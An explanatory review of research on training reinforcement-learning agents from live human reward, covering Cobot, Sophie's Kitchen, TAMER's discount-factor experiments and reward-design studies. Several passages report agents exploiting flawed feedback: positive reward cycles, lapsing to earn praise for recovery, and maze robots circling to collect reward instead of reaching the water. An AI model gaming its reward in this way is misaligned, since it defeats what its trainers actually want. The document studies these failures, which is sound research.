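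*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) gives further reason to doubt that users always hugged Cobot in response to what it had just done. Cobot published a ranking of its "playmates", the users who interacted with it most, and people competed to climb it. One told another user that she had worked hard to beat a rival. Hugging Cobot was a way of interacting with it, so a user could hug it to move up the ranking.

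According to the same article, when a user did something to Cobot, it could choose its response based on how other people had responded to that user. This helped with commands such as "zap", which gives the target a shock of static electricity, because some users zapped as a friendly greeting and others to show extreme displeasure. The reward system did not allow for such differences between users. It gave hugs a positive value and spanks a negative one, although users often exchanged both in play.

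### What Cobot learned from its keenest trainers

By 10 October, 254 users had given feedback on 3,171 of Cobot's actions, about one in twenty. Of these users, 218 had responded to 20 actions or fewer, and only 15 had responded to 50 or more. For most users, Cobot's policy stayed close to picking at random among its nine possible actions, either because they had given too little feedback or because they had no consistent preferences.

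It learned much more from a few persistent trainers, including two whom Isbell and colleagues call User M and User S.

| | User M | User S |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback events | 594 | 69 |
| Favourite actions | roll calls | comments on the room |
| Probability if Cobot chose at random | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Probability in the learned policy | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Entropy of the learned policy | 0.03 | 1.93 |

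Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is 2.2 when all nine actions are equally likely and zero when Cobot always takes the same one. A policy split equally between the two kinds of roll call would have an entropy of about 0.69, so User M's figure of 0.03 implies that Cobot had settled almost entirely on one of them.

To check that the policy matched the feedback, the researchers ranked the nine actions by the average reward User M gave them and again by how likely the learned policy was to choose them. As the 2006 article explains, they counted disagreements between the two rankings, allowing actions with nearly equal scores to swap positions. Agreement was almost perfect for User M and very strong for User S. Cobot's actual behaviour also shifted towards each trainer's favourite actions when that person came in, and returned to a more even mixture when they left.

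A few users' preferences depended on the situation. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User P followed Cobot to its own room, where it was usually alone, and trained it there to behave differently from how it behaved around other users.

In 2006 Isbell and colleagues called Cobot perhaps the first successful application of reinforcement learning in such a complex online community. That success depended on a few users. User M alone supplied nearly a fifth of the feedback events, and Cobot showed little learning for a typical user.

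### Falling reward while the policy improved

Engineers normally judge a reinforcement-learning program by its average reward, which should rise as it learns. Cobot's fell because people were commenting less, whether to praise or to complain. Isbell and colleagues also added up the feedback without regard to sign, so that a punishment counted as much as a reward. This total fell too, both overall and for Users M and S individually, whose preferences Cobot had learned. It would not have fallen if annoyed users had simply been replacing rewards with punishments.

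According to the researchers, once Cobot seemed to be behaving as these users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding its correct actions or to punish an occasional mistake. This makes sense if the users meant their rewards as messages about what they wanted, which they did not need to repeat once Cobot seemed to understand. If they had meant the rewards as compensation for good work, it would be puzzling that they gave fewer as Cobot improved.

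In the graded model of an action-signalling learner, repeated rewards soon add little. With the settings used for the three-cell row, one reward raises the learner's probability that a user wants roll calls from 0.5 to 0.88, a second raises it to 0.98, and a fourth adds only about 0.002. A user who has to type a command for each reward might reasonably stop after three. Cobot's users seem to have given feedback when they thought it would change something.

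A reward-maximising learner can misread a satisfied user's silence. If it counts silence as a reward of 0 and estimates the value of a roll call as a running average, moving a tenth of the way towards each new reward, its estimate falls from 1 to 0.12 after 20 roll calls without a comment, even though the user likes roll calls as much as ever. If a user ignores steady good behaviour but praises each recovery from a lapse, the learner can also gain net reward by repeatedly lapsing and recovering, which is known as a positive reward cycle.

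Cobot does not seem to have unlearned User M's preference in this way, since its policy for that user still gave roll calls a probability of 0.99. This may be partly because Cobot used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest methods of this type, a response of zero leaves those probabilities unchanged. Later designers wrote algorithms that treat silence as evidence.

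### Contentment, boredom or absence

Isbell and colleagues also attribute the decline to drifting tastes. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them when it was new could later irritate them. Cobot's history supports this. According to the 2006 article, the share of Living Room events directed at Cobot jumped from 3 in 1,000 to more than 50 in 1,000 when it began answering questions about its statistics. Interest surged again with later features, then settled at a higher level than before. Speaking up unprompted was another new feature. User O's dislike of repeated roll calls is a small example of the same weariness. Cobot could learn about that dislike because its description of the situation included recent roll calls, but it had no comparable record of how many months a joke had been in use.

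Most users probably stopped giving feedback because they tried the new commands a few times and lost interest. Satisfaction cannot be the reason, because Cobot's policy for them was nearly random and they had no learned behaviour to be satisfied with. It is a more plausible explanation for the 15 most active trainers, who supplied at least two-fifths of the feedback and so had a large effect on the average.

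Even for Users M and S, though, this is an inference. User M may have been happy with the roll calls, tired of them, or tired of typing "reward". The published averages also do not distinguish a user who responded to fewer of the actions they saw from one who visited less often. The most dissatisfied users could also stop giving feedback, because LambdaMOO had a "gag" command that hid everything a chosen character said, and Cobot had a command that stopped it from speaking aloud for a while. Isbell and colleagues mention both commands in their 2006 article, along with complaints that Cobot filled the room with unwanted text. That article reports the same five months of feedback as the first paper, so it cannot settle the question.

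An experiment could tell contentment from boredom by making a well-trained agent misbehave, since a contented teacher should start commenting again and a bored one might not. Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents* (2012), did something close to this with students who trained a program to play Tetris by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. For one group, the program deliberately chose worse moves whenever feedback became sparse. Across all 79 students, the deliberate mistakes made no significant difference to how often they gave feedback. But many students had never taught the program to play well, so the mistakes would hardly have stood out. Among those who had, the misbehaving program received more feedback than one that always played its best, though the comparison was between only 10 people and 16, and the result was marginal (p < 0.1).

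Studies of robots and other social agents also suggest that people teach more when something is wrong. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed people videos of a robot arm making a salad, sometimes with mistakes such as adding dishwasher pods. People spent longer teaching after errors. They had to comment on every video at least once, so the study could not show whether success would have made them stop. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Chi and Malle in which people instructed social agents less often as the agents made fewer inappropriate responses, which is closer to Cobot's case.

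The amount of feedback also depends on what the teacher can see. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train a Tetris program, some with an extra graph on the screen. People trained for longer and gave more feedback when the graph showed either the program's past scores or its uncertainty about its next move. The score graph also helped them train a better player. The uncertainty graph drew the most feedback, but the program ended up playing worse than with no graph.

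## Sophie's Kitchen: rewards given as advice about what to do next

Cobot credited each hug to the last action it had chosen, even when the user was responding to something else. A reward can also refer to something the learner has not done yet. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Many of them rewarded an object because they wanted Sophie to use it next, but the algorithm treated the reward as praise for whatever Sophie had just done.

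### Baking a cake by trial and error

Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down or use it on another object, but can hold only one thing at a time. The task is to put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. One solution in Thomaz (2006), *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, takes 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

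Sophie learned by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75, low enough that a learner on the three-cell row would go through the door. Sophie received a reward of −0.04 for every step short of the goal. A disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven, gave a reward of −1 and sent Sophie back to the start. The teacher added rewards between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up or down. Sophie kept moving while the teacher did this, and if several rewards arrived during one action, only the latest counted.

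Teachers could also click on an object before giving a reward, to show that the reward was about that object. The instructions described these object rewards as feedback, like any other reward. The algorithm did not use the choice of object, because the researchers had included the option only to find out what people were trying to communicate.

Seventeen of the 18 participants taught Sophie the task. The participants had more experience with machine learning than most people, rating it 3.7 out of 7 on average. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone.

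### Praise for an empty bowl

If people had used object rewards as feedback, they would have clicked on the object that Sophie had used last. Eight of the 18 gave fewer than half of their object rewards that way. Fifteen people rewarded the bowl or the tray at least once while it stood empty on the shelf and Sophie was facing it. In interviews, many said they had been showing Sophie which object to use next, though others said they had not understood what object rewards meant.

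Thomaz and colleagues argue that a reward for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf could only be guidance, because no correct sequence passes through that situation after the start. This is a little too strong, because the tray stays on the shelf until step 20 of the 28-step solution, and a teacher could click on it to praise Sophie for turning back to fetch it. The evidence also comes only from rewards that people attached to objects. Ordinary rewards don't show whether the teacher was thinking of the last action or the next one.

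Q-learning can pass a reward back to earlier actions, but it cannot assign one to an action the agent has not yet taken. Suppose Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf by mistake, and the teacher clicks on the bowl and gives it a reward of 1, meaning "take the bowl". With Sophie's learning rate of 0.3 and all estimates starting at zero, the value of putting the flour back rises to about 0.29, while the value of taking the bowl stays at zero. Thomaz and colleagues call such rewards anticipatory.

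### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. The researchers first thought that Sophie had earned more praise by improving, but most people already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that Knox and Stone later confirmed this bias toward positive rewards, which can give a far-sighted agent an incentive to put off finishing a task.

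Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a child, and several said in interviews that they thought praise would work better. Or they may have stopped using punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

A later experiment supports the first explanation. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article *Teachable robots*, reports that the researchers let people reward Sophie directly as well as the kitchen in general. The numbers of positive and negative rewards then evened out. At least some of the earlier praise had probably meant "keep trying", but a learning algorithm would treat it as approval of the last action, even if that action was wrong.

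### Teachers who changed their minds about the learner

Feedback became more frequent over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers, knowing about Cobot, had expected it to decline. Over the whole session, people gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action. Some participants said they had started to give more once they realised that their rewards were helping. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden, large improvements. Q-learning tends to look this way from outside because the agent explores almost at random and shows what it has learned only when it starts again after a failure.

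The difference from Cobot may be smaller than it seems. Sophie's teachers ended the session when they thought they had trained the robot well enough, whereas Cobot's contented users stayed in the room, so the average included their silence.

People also stopped using object rewards as training went on, and many said that these "did not seem to be working". They were right, since an object reward had the same effect as any other reward. Most people who trained the virtual dogs failed to adjust to a reward-maximising learner, but such a learner is harder to detect than a control that does nothing.

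### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed three changes based on the first study: a separate channel for guidance, a more visible response to errors, and behaviour that shows people what is going on inside the learner.

To give guidance, the teacher right-clicks an object while Sophie pauses before acting. Sophie then chooses at random among the available actions that involve that object. A click on the bowl might lead Sophie to pick it up or to use the spoon on it. The click itself does not change any estimated value, so a badly chosen click may waste a move but does not teach Sophie that the previous action was good. Sophie still learns from the rewards that follow.

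Thomaz tested the change with untrained players and with an expert, who followed a strict protocol to train 20 agents with and without guidance. Guidance cut the number of attempts needed by 30% for the expert and 49% for the untrained players. It also reduced failures and led to an earlier first success. MacQuarrie reports a 39% reduction in the number of actions. Untrained players may have gained more because the expert was already giving nearly ideal rewards.

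Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first test of this method on a physical robot. A Nao, a small humanoid, had to examine magnetic objects, pick them up and sort them into two cups. The teacher watched through a webcam, gave rewards with one mouse button and used the other to point the robot to a part of the table or to one of its arms. The researchers described the objects to the robot with either one feature, which gave 360 possible states, or four, which gave 6,480.

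| | Actions needed | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 360 states, reward only | 135 | 18 minutes |
| 360 states, reward and guidance | 82 | 14 minutes |
| 6,480 states, reward only | 367 | 55 minutes |
| 6,480 states, reward and guidance | 201 | 31 minutes |

Guidance saved more when there were more states, as expected if its main benefit is keeping the robot out of irrelevant ones. But each row averages only three trials, and one of the researchers did all the teaching, after a lot of practice. By a fixed rule, this teacher commented mainly after mistakes. Without guidance, the rewards added up to less than zero, so they lacked the positive bias of ordinary teachers' rewards.

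Ordinary teachers had much more trouble when the same laboratory later asked 31 people, six of whom called themselves expert roboticists, to train a Nao to catch small toy bugs on a table. After ten minutes of rewards and guidance, even the best-trained robot had learned the right action in only about 22% of situations. Many people saw no improvement until the end, and some stopped giving rewards or tried a different pattern of rewards. The same participants taught the robot's two arm movements more accurately with a method that let them choose its next action outright or correct its last one.

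### Undoing the last action

Thomaz argues that a person who punishes an action usually also wants the learner to put things right. In a modified version of the game, any reward below −0.25 made Sophie lower its estimate for the last action, as before, and also reverse that action if possible. Sophie could turn back, put down what it had picked up or pick up what it had put down, but it could not take flour out of a bowl. If Sophie turned towards the oven with the eggs, the teacher could now punish the turn to make it turn away before it put them in.

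In an online experiment, 97 people trained either this version or the standard one.

| Average per player | Standard | With undo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | −37% |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 | −40% |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 | −21% |
| Actions in the whole training | 256 | 224 | −12% |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 | −13% |

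The reduction in total actions could be due to chance (p = 0.095), while the other reductions were statistically significant. All of the reduction in actions came before the first success. After that, players with the undo version took about 59 further actions on average, and players without it took about 47. Undo seems to have been most useful for avoiding disasters while Sophie still knew very little.

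Reversing the last action after a negative reward can also be the wrong response. If Sophie has correctly picked up the flour and the teacher gives the eggs a negative reward, meaning "don't take those next", Sophie puts the flour down again. People also do not always want a mistake reversed. Thomaz programmed Leonardo, a physical robot that learned through spoken dialogue, to treat "not quite" as a sign that the teacher would lead it through the rest of the task. Reversing would have been wrong there because the robot had only stopped too early. Thomaz expects a learner to need both responses.

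### Looking before acting

The third change let the teacher see when Sophie was uncertain. Before each action, Sophie looked for one second at each object involved in the actions with the highest estimated values. If several actions seemed about equally good, it looked at several objects and took longer to act.

More than 75 people played the version with guidance online, some with the gaze behaviour and some without. Thomaz compared the share of guidance they gave when Sophie had few good options with the share they gave when it had many. With gaze, the share given when Sophie had three or more options rose from 36% to 48%, and the share given when it had three or fewer fell from 85% to 79%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because moments with exactly three options count in both.) With the gaze behaviour, people therefore gave more of their guidance when Sophie was uncertain. The longer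 pauses at those moments may explain some of this, because they gave people more time to click. In this comparison, Thomaz measured when people gave guidance, not whether Sophie learned faster.

An experiment with Leonardo did measure time, though in a task without rewards. People taught the robot the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. Nine people worked with a version that followed their pointing with its eyes and looked confused when it had not understood, and nine with a version that gave no such signs unless asked. People with the expressive version finished in 105 seconds on average, compared with 176 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). In sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 and 293 seconds, and that difference was significant. People with the expressive version could see a misunderstanding as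 it happened and correct it before it caused trouble.

### What people still use rewards for

A guidance button lets people give advice about the next action, but they can still use rewards to send other messages. Sophie's teachers also used rewards for encouragement, and moving some of that encouragement out of the reward signal required another channel. Designers can add a button only for a purpose that someone has already noticed. The learner also still adds up the remaining rewards, so guidance alone does not remove positive reward cycles.

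*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a learner that accepts feedback on what it intends to do as well as on what it has done. Its designers adapted TAMER, a method in which a program learns to predict a person's feedback, and used it to teach a humanoid robot named Nexi to move around in response to people. They point out that people scold a child or a dog that is clearly about to do something harmful. A robot that understands such a warning can learn to avoid an accident without first causing one. The designer must still find a way to tell whether each response refers to the past action or the intended one.

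People seem to give more help when they can only suggest actions than when they can only judge them. Bignold and colleagues asked 20 students with no experience of machine learning to help a simulated car get out of a valley by rocking back and forth to build up speed. Ten could approve or disapprove of the car's last action, adding 1 to its reward or subtracting 1. The other ten could tell the car to accelerate left or right, and the car did so immediately. All 20 had been told the best strategy beforehand. Those who suggested actions responded at nearly twice the rate of those who judged them, and their advice was more accurate.

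A suggestion can also contain more information than a judgement. With eight possible actions, naming the right one gives the learner three bits, while "right" or "wrong" gives it one. But the students who made suggestions could also see the car obey them, which may have kept them interested. They rated the car as better at following advice than the students who judged its actions did, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues counted it as significant only because they set their threshold at 0.11. Most people in both groups said they were happy with how much they had interacted, so those who judged actions do not seem to have felt they were giving too little help.

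## The discount-factor experiments: how far ahead an agent should count human reward

Sophie's algorithm used a discount factor of 0.75, so a reward ten steps ahead counted only about 6% as much as an immediate one. With programmed rewards, engineers rarely choose a value below 0.9. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that nearly every system trained by people had looked ahead less than usual. Cobot used 0.7, for example, and Suay and Chernova's robot used 0.75. One group had used 0.99, but its agent took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted only about 13% as much as an immediate one. Nobody had pointed out or explained this pattern. In six experiments, Knox and Stone varied how far ahead the agent looked, whether the task ended at the goal, and how thoroughly the agent could plan.

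### TAMER: predicting feedback and looking no further

Knox and Stone had themselves introduced the most short-sighted method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), in 2009. A TAMER agent learns to predict a person's feedback and takes the action it expects to get the best feedback.

People need time to react, so a key press is usually a response to something that happened a moment earlier. TAMER divides the feedback from each press among the agent's recent actions, according to how likely each is to have prompted it. In one version, the agent took a step every 0.8 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that people respond 0.15 to 0.4 seconds after an event, with every delay in that range equally likely. If someone presses the reward key 0.25 seconds after a new step begins, they could be responding to any moment from 0.15 seconds before the step began to 0.1 seconds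 after. The previous action therefore gets 60% of the reward and the new one gets 40%.

An action's label is the sum of the shares it receives. TAMER then uses supervised learning to fit a model R̂(s, a) to the labelled examples. The model predicts the person's feedback for action a in state s, and can generalise to actions the person has never judged. Knox and Stone recommend giving recent examples more weight, because a trainer's standards probably change during a session.

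To choose an action, the agent compares the predictions for everything it could do now. A far-sighted agent with the same model would instead maximise

R̂(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the second term is the discounted value of what it could collect afterwards. At γ = 0 that term disappears and only TAMER's rule remains.

Zhang and colleagues explain why counting only immediate reward might suit human feedback. TAMER assumes that the trainer has an ideal policy in mind, and that the feedback roughly measures how good an action is if the agent follows that policy from then on. Someone who praises a turn towards the door has already considered where the turn leads. If the agent also added the praise it expects for later steps, it would count the same progress twice.

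TAMER maximises the feedback it predicts a person will give, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies it as reward replacement, where this prediction takes the place of a task reward. But because the agent doesn't add up feedback over time, it gains nothing by repeating a loop of actions to collect more.

### The same feedback at fifteen discount factors

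In an earlier study, 19 people trained TAMER agents in mountain car, the task of rocking a simulated car out of a valley. Knox and Stone used the finished model of each person's feedback, unchanged, as the reward for another learning program. They ran this program for 4,000 attempts at each of 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, and stopped any attempt that reached 400 steps.

At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 attempts with any of the 19 models, the worst possible performance. The same happened with 18 of the models at γ = 0.99. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt, which it was built to maximize, at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each drove round roughly the same circuit until time ran out. Performance at γ = 1 was often good at first and then collapsed quickly.

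These trainers had been teaching agents that responded only to immediate feedback, and had probably adapted to them. A person teaching a far-sighted agent might see it going in circles and start punishing it. To find out whether the punishment would help, Knox and Stone needed people to train agents that already used the discount factor being tested.

### A maze that ends at the goal

People recruited through Mechanical Turk trained a simulated robot in a maze of 30 cells. Their instructions were to teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible, which takes at least 19 steps. They had one key for reward (+1) and one for punishment (−1), and could press repeatedly for stronger feedback. Training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

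The robot used VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER's model of feedback with value iteration, a standard planning method. The program had a correct map and recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, so the robot's behaviour was always close to the best for the predicted feedback and the chosen discount factor. Poor planning therefore could not explain a failure to reach the water.

Ten people trained a robot at γ = 0, eight at 0.7, ten at 0.9, seven at 0.99 and seven at 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The published significance tests correspond to full success (five arrivals) for 10 of 10 robots at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. The groups were small, but a difference as large as the one between γ = 0 and γ = 1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0006).

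Trainers adapted to some extent. At γ = 0, all of them gave more reward than punishment, whereas at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. In each group, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than all the others.

This is a problem because people consistently favor praise. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the mountain car. Of these, 45 had given more reward than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

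Because there were only 30 cells, the researchers could also check each trainer's feedback model for positive reward cycles. They found at least one cycle in 35 of the 42 models, or 83%. (An overview in the same article gives 86.6%, but the first account of the experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), also reports 35 of 42.) Half of the people who punished more than they rewarded had created a cycle. The count includes any loop with a net gain. At a discount factor of 0.7, such a loop can still be worth less than finishing, which helps explain why most robots in that group succeeded.

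A designer could get rid of the cycles by making all feedback negative, so that every extra step adds to the punishment. Knox and Stone reject this because the robot would then try to end the task in any way it could. If the maze contained a pit as well as water, falling into the pit would also stop the punishment.

### Removing the end of the task

Instead, they changed what happened at the goal. When the robot reached the water, it returned to the start and kept counting rewards, so its algorithm treated the task as endless.

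To see why this might help, suppose a trainer's feedback is too high by the same amount c on every step. In a task without an end, this adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. In a task that ends after n steps, the surplus adds only c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a robot that reaches the water in 19 steps gains about 8.7 from the surplus, while one that never reaches it gains 50, because reaching the water ends the task and the robot receives no more praise. On the three-cell row, a learner that returned to cell 1 after going through the door could earn 1 on every step, which is more than it could earn by shuttling.

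Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with this change and larger groups of 20 to 23 people. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 robots reached the water all five times; at 0.99, 19 of 23 did; and even at 1, which is generally unsuitable for endless tasks, 12 of 23 did. The 0.99 group had the highest success rate, though they found no significant difference among the groups below γ = 1. They describe this as the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted agent with live human reward. At discount factors of 0.9 and below, robots that received more praise now tended to perform better, as one would normally expect.

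This result limits what can be concluded from the virtual dogs. Ordinary people's feedback can work as a reward even for an agent that plans far ahead, if finishing the task does not end the feedback. But the equal success rates give no reason to prefer a far-sighted agent if the only aim is to get the robot to the water by a route the trainer already knows.

### Learning the goal instead of the steps

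The best argument for treating feedback as a reward is that an agent that plans ahead can learn more than a list of correct moves. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 only when the robot reaches the water. At γ = 0, the robot learns which move to make in the last cell and nothing about the cells before it. A far-sighted robot with a map can work out the whole route from this single reward, and can find another if somebody blocks the first. It might also find a better route than its trainer knew. The myopic robot needs its trainer to judge its moves step by step, which Knox and Stone compare to micromanagement.

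People's feedback may not contain this kind of information. A person who gives 1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one has described a policy, and the robot would learn nothing more about the purpose of the task. Several trainers said they had done roughly this. Knox and Stone therefore tested the robots that had learned the maze successfully in the version without an end.

The researchers first started each robot from ten different cells away from the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited during training. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 robots reached the water from all ten cells within 100 steps. Robots trained with lower discount factors did so less often. They may also have visited fewer of these cells during training, so the discount factor might not explain the whole difference.

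In the other test, the researchers blocked the usual route two cells before the water and gave the robots 100 steps to reach it another way.

| Discount factor in training | Robots that found another way |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.7 | none |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

Nearly half of the robots with a discount factor of 0.99 had learned enough about where the water was to get around the obstacle. The other ten had learned one route that worked and could not find another. Even with a good planner, then, the robots learned the goal from human feedback only some of the time.

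Neither test measured whether a robot could find a better solution than its trainer, which Knox and Stone mention only as a prospect. An agent can also surpass its teacher without looking far ahead. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained with Deep TAMER, a later version of TAMER that also uses γ = 0, outperformed their trainers. Like the sports coach, a person can recognise a good move without being able to make it. A far-sighted agent could in principle find a good move that its trainer would not have recognised.

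### When the agent cannot plan everything

Recalculating the value of every state is feasible with 30 cells, but not in a task with millions of states. Agents in larger tasks usually focus on states they can reach soon. Knox and Stone built a version that plans this way, by simulating 40-step paths from the robot's current position, and tested it at γ = 0.99 in the maze without an end.

It did much worse than the robot with complete planning, needing an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93. The researchers suspect that the trainers' tendency to praise was again the cause. Every value started at zero, and praise raised the values of cells the robot had already visited, so these looked better than unvisited ones. The robot therefore stayed near them and updated their values even more often. While it stayed there, the trainer could not teach it to approach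 the water by rewarding it for getting close.

Starting with optimistic values would push the robot to explore, but it would then ignore its trainer for a long time, which had gone badly with the virtual dogs. Knox and Stone suggested starting values near the average reward but did not test them. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) instead uses demonstrations to help a far-sighted TAMER agent plan.

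With limited planning, removing the end of the task no longer clearly improved overall performance, but it may have made good behaviour more stable. Of the robots that completed a perfect run early on, 4 of 11 later relapsed when the task was endless, compared with 7 of 9 when it ended at the water (p = 0.09). In mountain car, removing the end helped at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, but performance still fell sharply above 0.9.

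In another experiment, which added the pit, the robot with limited planning did better than the one with complete planning when the maze ended at the pit or the water, because it was less likely to find loops that its trainer had accidentally made rewarding overall. People had also done better with the virtual dogs that were worse at maximising reward.

Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for practical systems, where limited planning is hard to avoid, and far-sighted learning in tasks without an end for research. In 2012, they had suggested that researchers might need to stop calling this kind of feedback "reward" if γ = 0 turned out to be best in general.

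### Why ordinary praise fails the shaping theorem

The bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell allow for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential of a state. Over a journey of n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The final term vanishes too, either because the task ends and the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, or because the task goes on forever with γ below 1 and γⁿ shrinks towards zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy gets the same bonus, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

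Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the condition is necessary. A designer who uses any other kind of bonus risks making a worse policy optimal, unless they know more about the environment. Wiewiora (2011) showed that an agent that receives permitted bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as one that instead starts with estimates based on the potential.

At γ = 1, permitted bonuses add up to zero around any loop, because the loop ends in the state where it began. The feedback of at least 35 of the 42 maze trainers therefore fails this condition, as does the net reward people gave the virtual dogs for the six-step loop. To meet it, a trainer would have to subtract exactly as much reward when the learner lost progress as they had given when it made progress, even if it went forward by one route and back by another.

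The theorem also explains why removing the end of the task helped. In an endless task, a constant surplus of c per step is a permitted bonus, because giving every state a potential of −c/(1 − γ) produces it. If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, so the surplus on the last step would have to be c/(1 − γ) instead of c. At c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the trainer would have to give 50 for reaching the water, by pressing a key worth 1 fifty times.

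Knox and Stone point out in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* that part of the confusion comes from the word "shaping". B. F. Skinner used it for training animals by rewarding closer and closer approximations to a behaviour. Reinforcement-learning researchers often use it only for combining extra rewards with the environment's own. A trainer who follows Skinner stops rewarding an early approximation once the animal can do better, so the same action earns different feedback at different stages of training, which no fixed potential can describe.

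### Experts who grade each state

Researchers who know the theorem don't always apply it. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple checks for errors in reward functions and applied them to published work on self-driving cars. In every publication they surveyed, the researchers had chosen their rewards by trial and error.

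In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design a reward for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

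A reward of 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have described the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the experts added something else, usually to encourage drinking. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each person's final reward. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards produced the intended behaviour. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the experts had written a reward that failed to describe the task.

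One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they reasoned was best, and −1 for being both, which was worst. They gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which seemed fairly good, and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent collects 0.3 on every step there, but if it goes to the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 on each step back.

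While thinking aloud, 83% of participants graded the states in this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up the rewards. Booth and colleagues directly link this to the earlier finding that non-experts give feedback as if the agent were myopic. Knox and Stone worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent confirmation. The second study also covered only one small task, and writing four numbers in advance differs from reacting to an agent's behaviour. But its participants had studied the algorithm, so not knowing that it maximises a total cannot explain their mistake.

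The discount factor can also determine whether a particular set of reward values works. When every combination earned −1 except "neither hungry nor thirsty", which earned 0.1, agents with γ = 0.8 spent an average of roughly 94,000 training steps without hunger. With γ = 0.99, the average was about 13,000, a problem that testing only at 0.8 would not have revealed.

### Live feedback after TAMER

Later versions of TAMER kept its basic design but replaced its simple models with neural networks. Deep TAMER predicts a person's feedback from screen images, and its developers used it to train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) also describes DQN-TAMER, which trains one agent on the person's feedback and another on the game's own reward, then acts on a weighted average of their policies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning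 from Human Feedback* (2025) counts TAMER among the first methods to resemble modern RLHF, in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and use it to train another model.

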